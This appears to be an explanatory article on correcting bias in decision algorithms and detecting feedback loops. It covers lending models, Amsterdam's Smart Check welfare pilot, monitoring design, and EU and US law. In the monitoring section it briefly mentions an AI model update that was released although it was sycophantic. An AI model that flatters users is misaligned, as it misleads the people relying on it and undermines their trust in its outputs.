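Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Take the employer whose recruiters invited 60 percent of men and 40 percent of equally qualified women to interview, and suppose that 500 men and 500 women applied. A common formula gives each example the weight

*w* = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Each example's weight is the expected share of examples with the same gender and outcome, if invitations had nothing to do with gender, divided by their actual share. Half of the applicants were women and half of all applicants got an invitation, so we would expect invited women to make up 25 percent of the data. They make up only 20 percent, so each one counts as 1.25 examples. A rejected man also counts as 1.25, while an invited man or a rejected woman counts as 0.83. In the weighted data, both groups have an invitation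 rate of 50 percent.

The formula removes the whole difference between the groups, whatever caused it. That is correct in this case because the applicants were equally qualified. If part of the difference reflected a difference in qualifications, the weights would remove that part too.

Setting a separate threshold for each group changes decisions without changing the model. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. In group B, 70 percent of applicants qualify, compared with 20 percent in group A. Another 20 percent of group A have a 70 percent chance of repaying, so lowering group A's threshold to 70 percent would double its approval rate to 40 percent.

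A deprivation index combines figures such as income, education and housing into one score for each small area. An agency can then give residents of the most deprived areas a larger share of a scarce resource. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for 100 doses of a drug and 200 of them live in deprived areas. An ordinary lottery would give those 200 people about 20 doses. If they each got two tickets and everyone else got one, they would hold a third of the tickets and win about 32 doses, slightly less than a third because nobody can win twice.

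| Technique | Before | Adjustment | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 60% of men and 40% of women invited in the training data | Weights of 1.25 and 0.83 | 50% of each |
| Group threshold | 70% of B and 20% of A approved | Threshold for A falls from 80% to 70% | 70% of B and 40% of A approved |
| Deprivation index | 20 of 100 doses go to deprived areas | Two tickets for each resident | About 32 of 100 |

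Pennsylvania used a weighted lottery during the COVID-19 pandemic to allocate a scarce antibody treatment, tixagevimab with cilgavimab. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* explains that every eligible high-risk person had some chance of treatment, and the organisers could raise the odds for some people to reduce disparities in COVID-19 outcomes. Staff searched electronic health records for eligible people instead of waiting for them to ask. The programme also barred distribution outside the lottery, opened infusion centres in several regions, and offered transport or home injections to people who needed them.

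Those practical measures matter as much as the weights. In the invented lottery, if only half of the winners from deprived areas took up their dose, compared with 80 percent of other winners, the deprived areas' share of the doses used would fall from 32 to 23 percent.

The choice of index also affects how deprived an area looks. *Disadvantage Indices Deployed to Promote Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* compares the design of several indices that American authorities used. The Area Deprivation Index scores small blocks of streets, while two others score larger census tracts, where the overall score can obscure a poor neighbourhood if the tract is dense and mostly prosperous. The indices also weight their variables differently. The review does not quantify how the indices changed the allocation.

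### How extra loans can lower a group's scores

Each of these corrections can equalise something today and still leave the disadvantaged group worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of lending in which each loan changes the borrower's credit score. The change in a group's mean score is

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*),

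where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the chance that the lender approves someone with that score, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in a borrower's score. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero, and declines if it is negative.

In their experiment, repayment added 75 points and default took away 150. With a repayment chance of *p*, the expected change is

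75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150,

so a loan helps the average borrower only if *p* is above two-thirds. A lender that earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default needs *p* to be at least 80 percent. Borrowers with chances between 67 and 80 percent would therefore benefit on average from loans that the lender has no reason to make.

Suppose that of 100 applicants from group A, 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 percent chance, and 60 have a 40 percent chance. On average, a loan raises an applicant's score by 52.5 points in the first set, raises it by 7.5 points in the second, and lowers it by 60 points in the third. If the lender starts with the safest applicants, the group's mean score changes as follows.

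| Loans to group A | Change in mean score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | The lender's most profitable choice |
| 40 | +12.0 | Greatest improvement |
| 50 | +6.0 | Improvement, but less than with 20 loans |
| 60 | 0 | Stagnation |
| 70 | −6.0 | Decline |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while the extra loans go to people likely to repay, then falls. They use "relative harm" for any result worse than the profit-maximising one, and "active harm" for an actual decline.

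A rule that both groups must have the same approval rate, known as demographic parity, can lead to the outcome at the bottom of this table. Suppose group B is nine times as large as group A, and 70 percent of B's members have a 90 percent chance of repaying. As the lender raises both approval rates toward 70 percent, it makes nine extra loans to B for each extra loan to A. The loans to B earn $50 each on average, so even if the loan to A loses $200, the lender gains $250. It therefore approves 70 percent of each group, and A's mean score falls by 6 points. A's small size puts it at greater risk because the lender can cover its losses on A with profits from B.

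Another common rule, equal opportunity, requires the same approval rate among people who would repay. In this example it does even more damage, lowering A's mean score by 10.6 points. The lender approves 84 percent of B's eventual repayers, and has to approve about 78 percent of all applicants in group A to match that rate, because many of A's repayers are among its riskier applicants. But Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity avoids a decline in some cases where demographic parity causes one, and find that the reverse can also happen. Equal opportunity can even lead to fewer loans for A than profit-seeking would, when A is so unequal internally that the lender already approves a larger share of A's good borrowers than of B's.

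They also ran a simulation with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in which 18 percent of the population was Black and 82 percent White. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Profit-seeking and equal opportunity had similar effects on that average, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank was so cautious that none of the three rules led it to lend too much.

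The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose the gains, penalties and bank costs. The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. So the experiment shows that active harm is possible with realistic score distributions, but it doesn't show that any actual fair-lending rule has caused it.

The result also changes if the lender underestimates how likely the group is to repay. If the 60 applicants rated at 40 percent actually had a 70 percent chance of repaying, demographic parity would raise A's mean score by about 14 points, more than if the lender followed its own mistaken estimates. Liu and colleagues show more generally that underestimating a group makes fairness rules less likely to harm it. A lender therefore needs to know why a group's scores are low before it can predict how more loans will affect the group.

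One proposal is for the lender to directly maximise the disadvantaged group's expected score gain, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would make 40 loans to group A, giving up $1,000 compared with its most profitable choice. Demographic parity costs it $7,000 on the same 100 applicants and lowers their scores. The proposal is difficult to carry out because the lender has to predict how a loan will affect people, including people it has rarely lent to.

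### Planning over many rounds

Later research extends this question to repeated decisions. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of the field is that fairness in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* cites an example in which people adapt to the model, developers retrain it on the results, and a long-term disparity can develop even though each version meets the fairness rule.

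One response is to treat lending as a Markov decision process, as *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains. The state is the current condition of the population, such as each group's scores. Each decision brings an immediate reward and changes the next state, and an algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time. Unfairness can be included as a penalty in every round, with later rounds counting somewhat less.

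Suppose one policy closes a gap in approval rates immediately but damages scores, so the gap over four rounds is 0, 4, 8 and 12 points. Another policy leaves gaps of 6, 4, 2 and 0. If each round counts 90 percent as much as the one before, the totals are 18.8 and 11.2. The second policy is better overall, although an auditor who looked only at the first round would prefer the first. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) cites work showing that long-term fairness may require giving up some short-term gains.

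These methods require knowledge of how people will respond, or permission to experiment to find out. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes algorithms that first learn from historical data, then estimate the delayed effect from later outcomes and use that estimate as a reward. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a more cautious algorithm. The user sets a tolerance, such as 5 percent, and the probability that the algorithm returns a model with an unfair long-term impact stays below it. Any such guarantee is weaker if future applicants differ from those in the data.

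People correcting a system must also choose what to change. *When bias begets bias*, from Microsoft Research, summarises research that builds on Coate and Loury's model of workers who invest in skills. In its example, academically qualified students in one group score above 1200 on an admissions test and those in another score above 1500. A single threshold of 1400 gives the first group less reason to study. Fewer of them become qualified, and the university raises the threshold to 1500, which discourages them further.

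Separate thresholds for each group can remedy the inequality when test scores identify qualified students perfectly. When they do not, separate thresholds can keep a group's qualification rate low where a shared threshold would eventually have raised it. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified, such as school tuition, raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in both cases. Subsidising test preparation, however, may raise scores without improving anyone's education.

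A longer time horizon can also ease some conflicts between goals. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* cites a proof that fairness measures that conflict in a single round can become compatible once decisions affect the population. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* makes a related point about the trade-off between fairness and usefulness, but raises the question of how to set long-term targets when results take months or longer to appear. Most of this evidence comes from theory and simulation.

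### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Tests of corrected systems on real people are much rarer. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few public-sector AI systems have been independently evaluated in use. One exception is Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications. The city gave the model's code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which examined them with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

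Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. The tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and an algorithm had helped create the risk profiles. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find more of the applications with real errors, and avoid discrimination. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

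Smart Check used 15 features, such as assets and past benefits, none of which was gender, nationality or age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how each feature affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were sent for investigation. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee would then check whether the case needed investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

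The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the labels depended partly on investigators' judgement. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

Before using the model live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

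| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The measures conflict because the groups have different rates of cases worth investigating, which the table implies are about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch ones. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7 percent, it would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones.

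Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

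### The reweighting and the live pilot

The city then reweighted its training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of applicants in both groups. In internal tests, it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

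As a side effect, the correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure in the table. The city had also not checked for a gap between full-time parents and others. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened this gap too.

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot, and the direction of its bias had changed again. The city dates the pilot from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

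| Screening method | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men, non-Dutch and non-Western nationals |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, probably because most cases in the training data warranted investigation. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but Lighthouse had no clear explanation for the reversed bias.

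The City of Amsterdam's account is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published the figures for each group. But the city ran Lighthouse's tests, since privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither the city nor Lighthouse could directly compare the two over the same months.

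The two accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher. The difference would be 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. A pilot of this size could easily show such a gap by chance or miss a real one.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped it in late November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

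The city then went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards that as a decision too, and one that avoids the problem. The Pulitzer Center reported in June 2025 that Amsterdam had promised to study human bias in the process but had postponed the study several times. The case is good evidence that a correction can look successful on past applications and fail on new ones. It is weaker evidence that people would do better than the model, because the city did not hold its caseworkers to the same standard.

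In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had called for the city to end the project. It argued that the use of personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier advice had persuaded the city to remove age and other variables, but not to end the project.

### The dispute over using group membership

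Smart Check also illustrates both sides of a wider dispute about whether developers should use data on people's gender, ethnicity or nationality at all.

Supporters argue that nobody can find or repair a disparity without these data. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input but still wrongly flagged non-Western applicants nearly twice as often, because other features can carry similar information. The city discovered this only by comparing results across nationalities. It missed the disparity affecting parents because it never compared parents with other people. An institution that leaves group membership out of its system can therefore avoid awkward findings while the system still treats applicants unequally.

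Correcting a disparity often requires data on group membership. Amsterdam could not have calculated its weights without knowing applicants' nationalities. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, the exploring model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants when it had no data on race, ethnicity or gender. Arnold and colleagues used race to remove a disparity in bail predictions with almost no loss of accuracy. On this view, a rule that ignores group membership is not neutral if the groups are already treated differently in the records. If a given credit score represents a lower risk of default in one group than in another, a lender that applies the same threshold to both holds the first group to a higher standard.

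Opponents of group thresholds appeal to the individual's right to equal treatment. Under such thresholds, two applicants with identical files can get different decisions because of a characteristic that neither chose. The refused applicant may have had no part in past discrimination, and the approved one may never have suffered from it. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public algorithms, accepts the profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions, including that the system does not use protected characteristics such as gender.

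Correcting for ethnicity also raises a privacy objection, because an agency has to record or infer ethnicity and can later use the same data for a worse purpose. Welfare applicants cannot easily refuse, because they need the money. After the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch families had good reason to fear that the state would use such data against them. Errors in the records add to the risk. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, warns that a municipal algorithm may wrongly deny someone benefits if its data still include savings the person no longer has.

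Finally, correcting a system requires putting people into categories, and may make those categories more important. The category "non-Western" covers people with little in common. Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised Amsterdam, pointed out that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. But adding categories soon leaves too few people in each group for a reliable comparison. Five yes-or-no characteristics create 32 combinations, so a pilot with 1,600 people would have an average of 50 in each. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of them, that would be seven or eight people per combination.

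These objections are strongest against group thresholds, where a person's group membership directly affects the decision about them. Reweighting uses group membership only in training, although this still changes who gets flagged. An audit can keep membership data from both the model and the staff who make decisions. Amsterdam's arrangement with Lighthouse went further, since the journalists wrote the tests and the city ran them and shared only the totals.

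Methods that need no group data are useful where even this is impossible, but they are more limited. A deprivation index can direct help to poor areas without recording anyone's ethnicity, though it misses disadvantaged people who live elsewhere. The worst-case training proposed by Hashimoto and colleagues protects any sufficiently large group with high losses, but it cannot identify who is in that group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an unsupervised tool, which looks for patterns without group labels. Such a tool can show that an algorithm treats some cluster of people differently, but someone still needs to know who those people are to judge whether the difference is discrimination.

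## Detecting and interrupting a feedback loop

Amsterdam compared groups again during the live pilot and found that its correction had failed. Overall accuracy on new cases might not have revealed the problem. A system that affects which people and outcomes enter the data also affects the data developers test it on, so its accuracy can rise while a feedback loop gets worse.

In the voice assistant example, the error rate is 10 percent for native speakers and 40 percent for non-native speakers, who start as 20 percent of users. When many non-native speakers leave, overall accuracy rises even though the assistant has not improved for anyone, because native speakers make up a larger share of the remaining users. Retraining then lowers the error rate for native speakers to 9 percent and raises it for non-native speakers to 50 percent.

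| Stage | Accuracy on new recordings | Accuracy on recordings kept from launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 84% | 84% |
| After many non-native speakers leave | 88% | 84% |
| After retraining and further departures | 89% | 83% |

The recordings from launch keep the original mix of speakers, so they reveal the decline. Loops in lending can hide errors in other ways. A lender that charges more interest may cause the defaults it predicted, and it never records a mistake when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

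### Telling a loop from a change in the world

New data can also differ from old data for reasons unrelated to the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how its images look, and lists feedback loops as another cause of such shifts. A general check for unusual data, like the anomaly detection that aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* suggests, could flag shifts from either cause, and it could miss a loop that changes the data slowly.

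The best way to separate a system's effects from outside changes is to look at people whose treatment did not depend on the system. Suppose a lender's model sets interest rates, and over two years the default rate in group B rises from 10 to 16 percent. In a randomly chosen comparison group that pays a standard interest rate, B's default rate rises from 10 to 14 percent. An outside change, such as a recession, probably accounts for four percentage points of the increase, and the model's interest rates for the other two. Without the comparison group, the lender could easily blame all six points on the economy.

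Timing is weaker evidence. A gap that jumps after every update suggests that the system is involved. If the gap grows equally fast at companies without the system, that suggests an outside cause. A company can test directly whether its updates widen the gap by leaving a random set of users on an old version while it keeps updating the rest. If the gap grows only among users of the updated versions, the updates are contributing to it. Such tests need several rounds of retraining, which few studies of recommenders have included.

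The comparison group also has to be separate enough, and the two types of map in the Los Angeles policing trial were not. To measure a long-run loop, a police force would need to compare separate areas, each with its own records and forecasts.

### A monitoring design

A lender can build these comparisons into its ordinary work, starting by logging every decision with the applicant's probability of approval. If it approves everyone above its threshold and a random 2 percent of those below, it records 1 for the first group and 0.02 for the second. It needs these probabilities to weight the outcomes later, and it may be unable to reconstruct them after the threshold has changed. The log should also include the model version, the interest rate, any change made by staff, and the outcome once it is known.

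The lender then offers loans on standard terms to a small, randomly chosen share of applicants, whatever their score. An employer could interview a few applicants at random, and a chatbot company could ask a random sample of users for ratings instead of relying on volunteers. Where random decisions would be unacceptable, a branch that works without the software can serve as a comparison group. This is less reliable because its customers may differ from those of other branches.

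Next, the lender sets aside a fixed reference dataset with carefully checked labels and never trains on it. The lender tests every version of the model on this dataset, so a change in the results has to come from the model. The dataset will gradually become outdated. When replacing it, the lender should test one version on both the old and the new data to keep results comparable over time. A reference dataset also preserves any historical bias it had at the start.

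For every version, the lender calculates the same disparities in the ordinary data, the randomised slice and the reference dataset. It should also calculate them for groups it did not set out to protect, such as the full-time parents whom Amsterdam overlooked. It also needs to track who applies, because approval rates leave out people who have given up applying.

Finally, the lender decides in advance which result will halt an update. The rule should specify the measure, the limit, who can stop the release, and what happens next, such as keeping the previous version and pausing retraining. Deciding early makes it harder to explain away a bad result when other figures look good. OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts because users seemed to like it.

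A rule that is too sensitive will also cause trouble. If a lender runs 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent.

Lowering the chance to 0.4 percent per test would cut the yearly figure to about 5 percent, but the lender would take longer to notice a real problem.

### A gap of 12 points and a gap of 4

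Suppose the lender's ordinary records show that 92 percent of approved borrowers in group A repaid, compared with 80 percent in group B, a gap of 12 points. In the randomised slice, the figures are 84 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B, a gap of 4 points.

The 12-point gap correctly describes the loans the lender made, but it reflects the lender's choice of borrowers and the interest it charged them, as well as the applicants' circumstances. The 4-point gap is an estimate of how the groups would differ if the lender approved all of these applicants on the same terms. The 8-point difference is the effect of the lender's current decisions.

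The lender can divide those 8 points further by checking which people in the slice its model would have approved.

| Borrowers | Interest rate | A repaid | B repaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the randomised slice | Standard | 84% | 80% | 4 points |
| Those in the slice whom the model would approve | Standard | 92% | 85% | 7 points |
| Ordinary approved borrowers | Set by the model | 92% | 80% | 12 points |

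Selection adds 3 points, perhaps because B's thinner credit files make it harder for the model to find B's best applicants. Interest rates add the other 5. Weighting the ordinary data by selection probability would address the effect of selection but not that of interest rates, because those borrowers really did default more often when charged the higher rate.

The lender should not retrain on its ordinary records as they stand, because the next model would learn to predict a 12-point difference. But one comparison does not show that the loop is amplifying the gap. If the difference between the ordinary and randomised gaps had grown from 3 points two versions ago to 5 in the last version and 8 now, that would be a clear warning of amplification. A constant difference of 8 points would mean the distortion was steady.

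The 4-point gap can include the effects of low pay, past discrimination or earlier refusals that damaged people's credit, so it doesn't measure a natural difference between the groups either. If both gaps had been 12 points, current lending decisions would not explain the disparity, but a loop could still have changed people before they applied, as in Coate and Loury's model of hiring.

### Small groups and slow outcomes

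The slice has to be large enough to distinguish 4 points from 12. With *n* borrowers from each group, the margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √((0.84 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.20) / *n*).

This is 5.3 points with 400 borrowers per group and 10.6 points with 100, so the lender could not rule out a gap of 12 points with the smaller slice. If 1,000 members of group B apply each year, reaching 400 would take 20 years if the slice includes 2 percent of them and four years if it includes 10 percent. The lender could include a smaller percentage of group A, since its log would let it adjust for the different probabilities.

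With small samples, the wording of the halting rule can decide whether an update is released. Suppose the limit is a gap of 5 points, and the slice of 400 per group shows a gap of 4, with a range of about −1 to 9. A rule that halts an update only when the gap is clearly above 5 would allow the release, while a rule that permits an update only when the gap is clearly below 5 would stop it. The second rule is better when a wrongful refusal does serious harm, but it can also block an update that would have helped.

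Slow outcomes cause a similar problem. A lender that makes three-year loans and retrains its model every year will release several new versions before it knows how the first set of loans turned out. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier signal, but they are a proxy label and may predict default less well for one group than for another. Employers may have even less data on outcomes, since performance ratings were scarce even at the large company that Li and colleagues studied. Where outcomes take years, updating the model less often is safest.

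### Whether it is fair to randomise

Randomising is easiest to defend when nobody knows which option is better, or when there isn't enough of something for everyone, as in Pennsylvania's lottery for COVID-19 treatment. Meta randomly assigned users to chatbot versions, which was low-risk for most of them but would be harder to justify if the company suspected that one version harmed vulnerable users.

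The objection is stronger when the organisation has good reason to expect harm, as with a loan that the applicant probably cannot repay. Amsterdam avoided this problem in its first test, which had no consequences for applicants. Such a test works for welfare applications because experts can check the documents, but reviewing a loan file cannot establish whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In any live comparison, the halting rule should also end the experiment if people in the comparison group are clearly worse off.

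### Reviewers who defer to the system

Human review is often proposed as a safeguard, but it can fail because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Deman (2026) discusses automation bias and feedback loops as problems that arise when a system is in use. The two can reinforce each other when developers retrain a model on reviewers' decisions.

Suppose software flags 400 welfare applications for investigation, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers who had not seen its output would catch 60 of the mistakes, so the software's recorded accuracy on these applications would be 85 percent. If seeing the output makes reviewers miss 30 of those 60, the recorded accuracy rises to 92.5 percent. The true figure is 75 percent in both cases. The more reviewers defer to the software, the more accurate it appears, and the more of its mistakes enter the next training set as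 correct labels.

Some field evidence suggests that reviewers correct less than one might hope. In the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, most of the disparity remained after the doctors' review. This does not prove the doctors deferred to the software, since they may have had other reasons for their choices.

An organisation can measure how much reviewers defer to its software by giving them a random sample of cases without the software's output and comparing their decisions with those on similar cases where they saw it. This comparison may underestimate the software's influence, because working with a biased AI can also affect the judgements people make without it, as Glickman and Sharot found. Some of the blind reviews should therefore go to people who do not normally use the system.

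### The law in the European Union

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that occur. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, but a music recommender or a general chatbot would not normally qualify.

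The article covers a narrower range of loops than the classification by Pagan and colleagues. It clearly applies to a hiring model that keeps retraining on the people it selected, but it is less clear whether it applies to a credit model that never learns but changes borrowers' finances through the interest it sets.

Other provisions of the EU AI Act fill part of this gap. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. A recital, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists historical data as one source of bias and describes bias as a particular concern when outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, partly to address risks from systems that keep learning. Article 14 requires them to design systems so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias,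 the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short to follow a three-year loan, so a lender using the monitoring design above would have to keep some records for longer, within the limits of data protection law.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, Article 15(4) does not yet apply.

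| Systems | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The amended article does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, which matters for feedback loops.

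The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which already applies. It allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI, with particular emphasis on cases where outputs influence later inputs. It does not require these additional organisations to look for bias.

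Under these strict conditions, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect privacy but make long-term monitoring harder, because a loop can reopen a gap after the organisation has deleted the data that revealed it. The arrangement in Amsterdam, where the city ran the journalists' tests and shared only totals, would fit these conditions more easily than handing over individual records.

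### Disparate impact in the United States

The American legal doctrine most relevant to feedback loops is disparate impact. A neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A feedback loop can likewise widen a gap between groups without anyone intending it.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows disparate-impact claims in employment, but the federal government has retreated from enforcing those provisions. According to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC interpreted and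 applied them. According to Mondaq, the office's proposed approach would presume that tests and background checks are job-related, and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. The law firm Hinckley Allen notes that the opinion is not binding.

The EEOC also moved to withdraw its guidelines on how employers can justify selection procedures that affect groups unequally, sending the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

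The change has gone further in lending, where a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders can use to help disadvantaged groups. The consumer-law organisation NCLC reports that a pending lawsuit seeks to overturn it. A separate Justice Department rule limits Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funding, to intentional discrimination.

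A lender or employer that unintentionally widens a gap by retraining its model therefore faces less risk from federal agencies than it did two years ago. State law may still apply, and it remains strict in places such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Employers can also face private lawsuits.

### Mobley v. Workday

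The most prominent private lawsuit concerns Workday, which makes software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies that used the software rejected him more than 100 times. Judge Rita Lin rejected claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the case to continue on a disparate-impact theory, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

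In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to pursue their age claims together. The court reasoned that it was enough, at that stage, that the software allegedly took part in the decision by scoring or ranking applicants, even if it did not reject anyone automatically. An employer's human reviewers therefore do not necessarily protect a software company from such a claim.

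In 2026, Lin ruled that federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reported. She later refused to let Workday appeal that point early. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software used signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

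The plaintiffs asked in September to represent much larger classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Both motions are scheduled for a hearing on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has decided whether the software discriminated.

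The case is about the results of screening, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that the software's decisions changed its later data. Some of their allegations do resemble a feedback loop, however. They allege that one tool learns which candidates an employer dislikes and recommends fewer of them, and that Workday's algorithms learn from employers' existing staff. Workday disputes that it trains its AI this way and told the court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features.

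The evidence in the case also shows why monitoring has to begin early. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the case data did not include it. It also points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is useful but weak, because employers chose whether to use the feature and the reports came from people who had joined the lawsuit. Randomly assigning the feature to some job openings would have given much clearer evidence.

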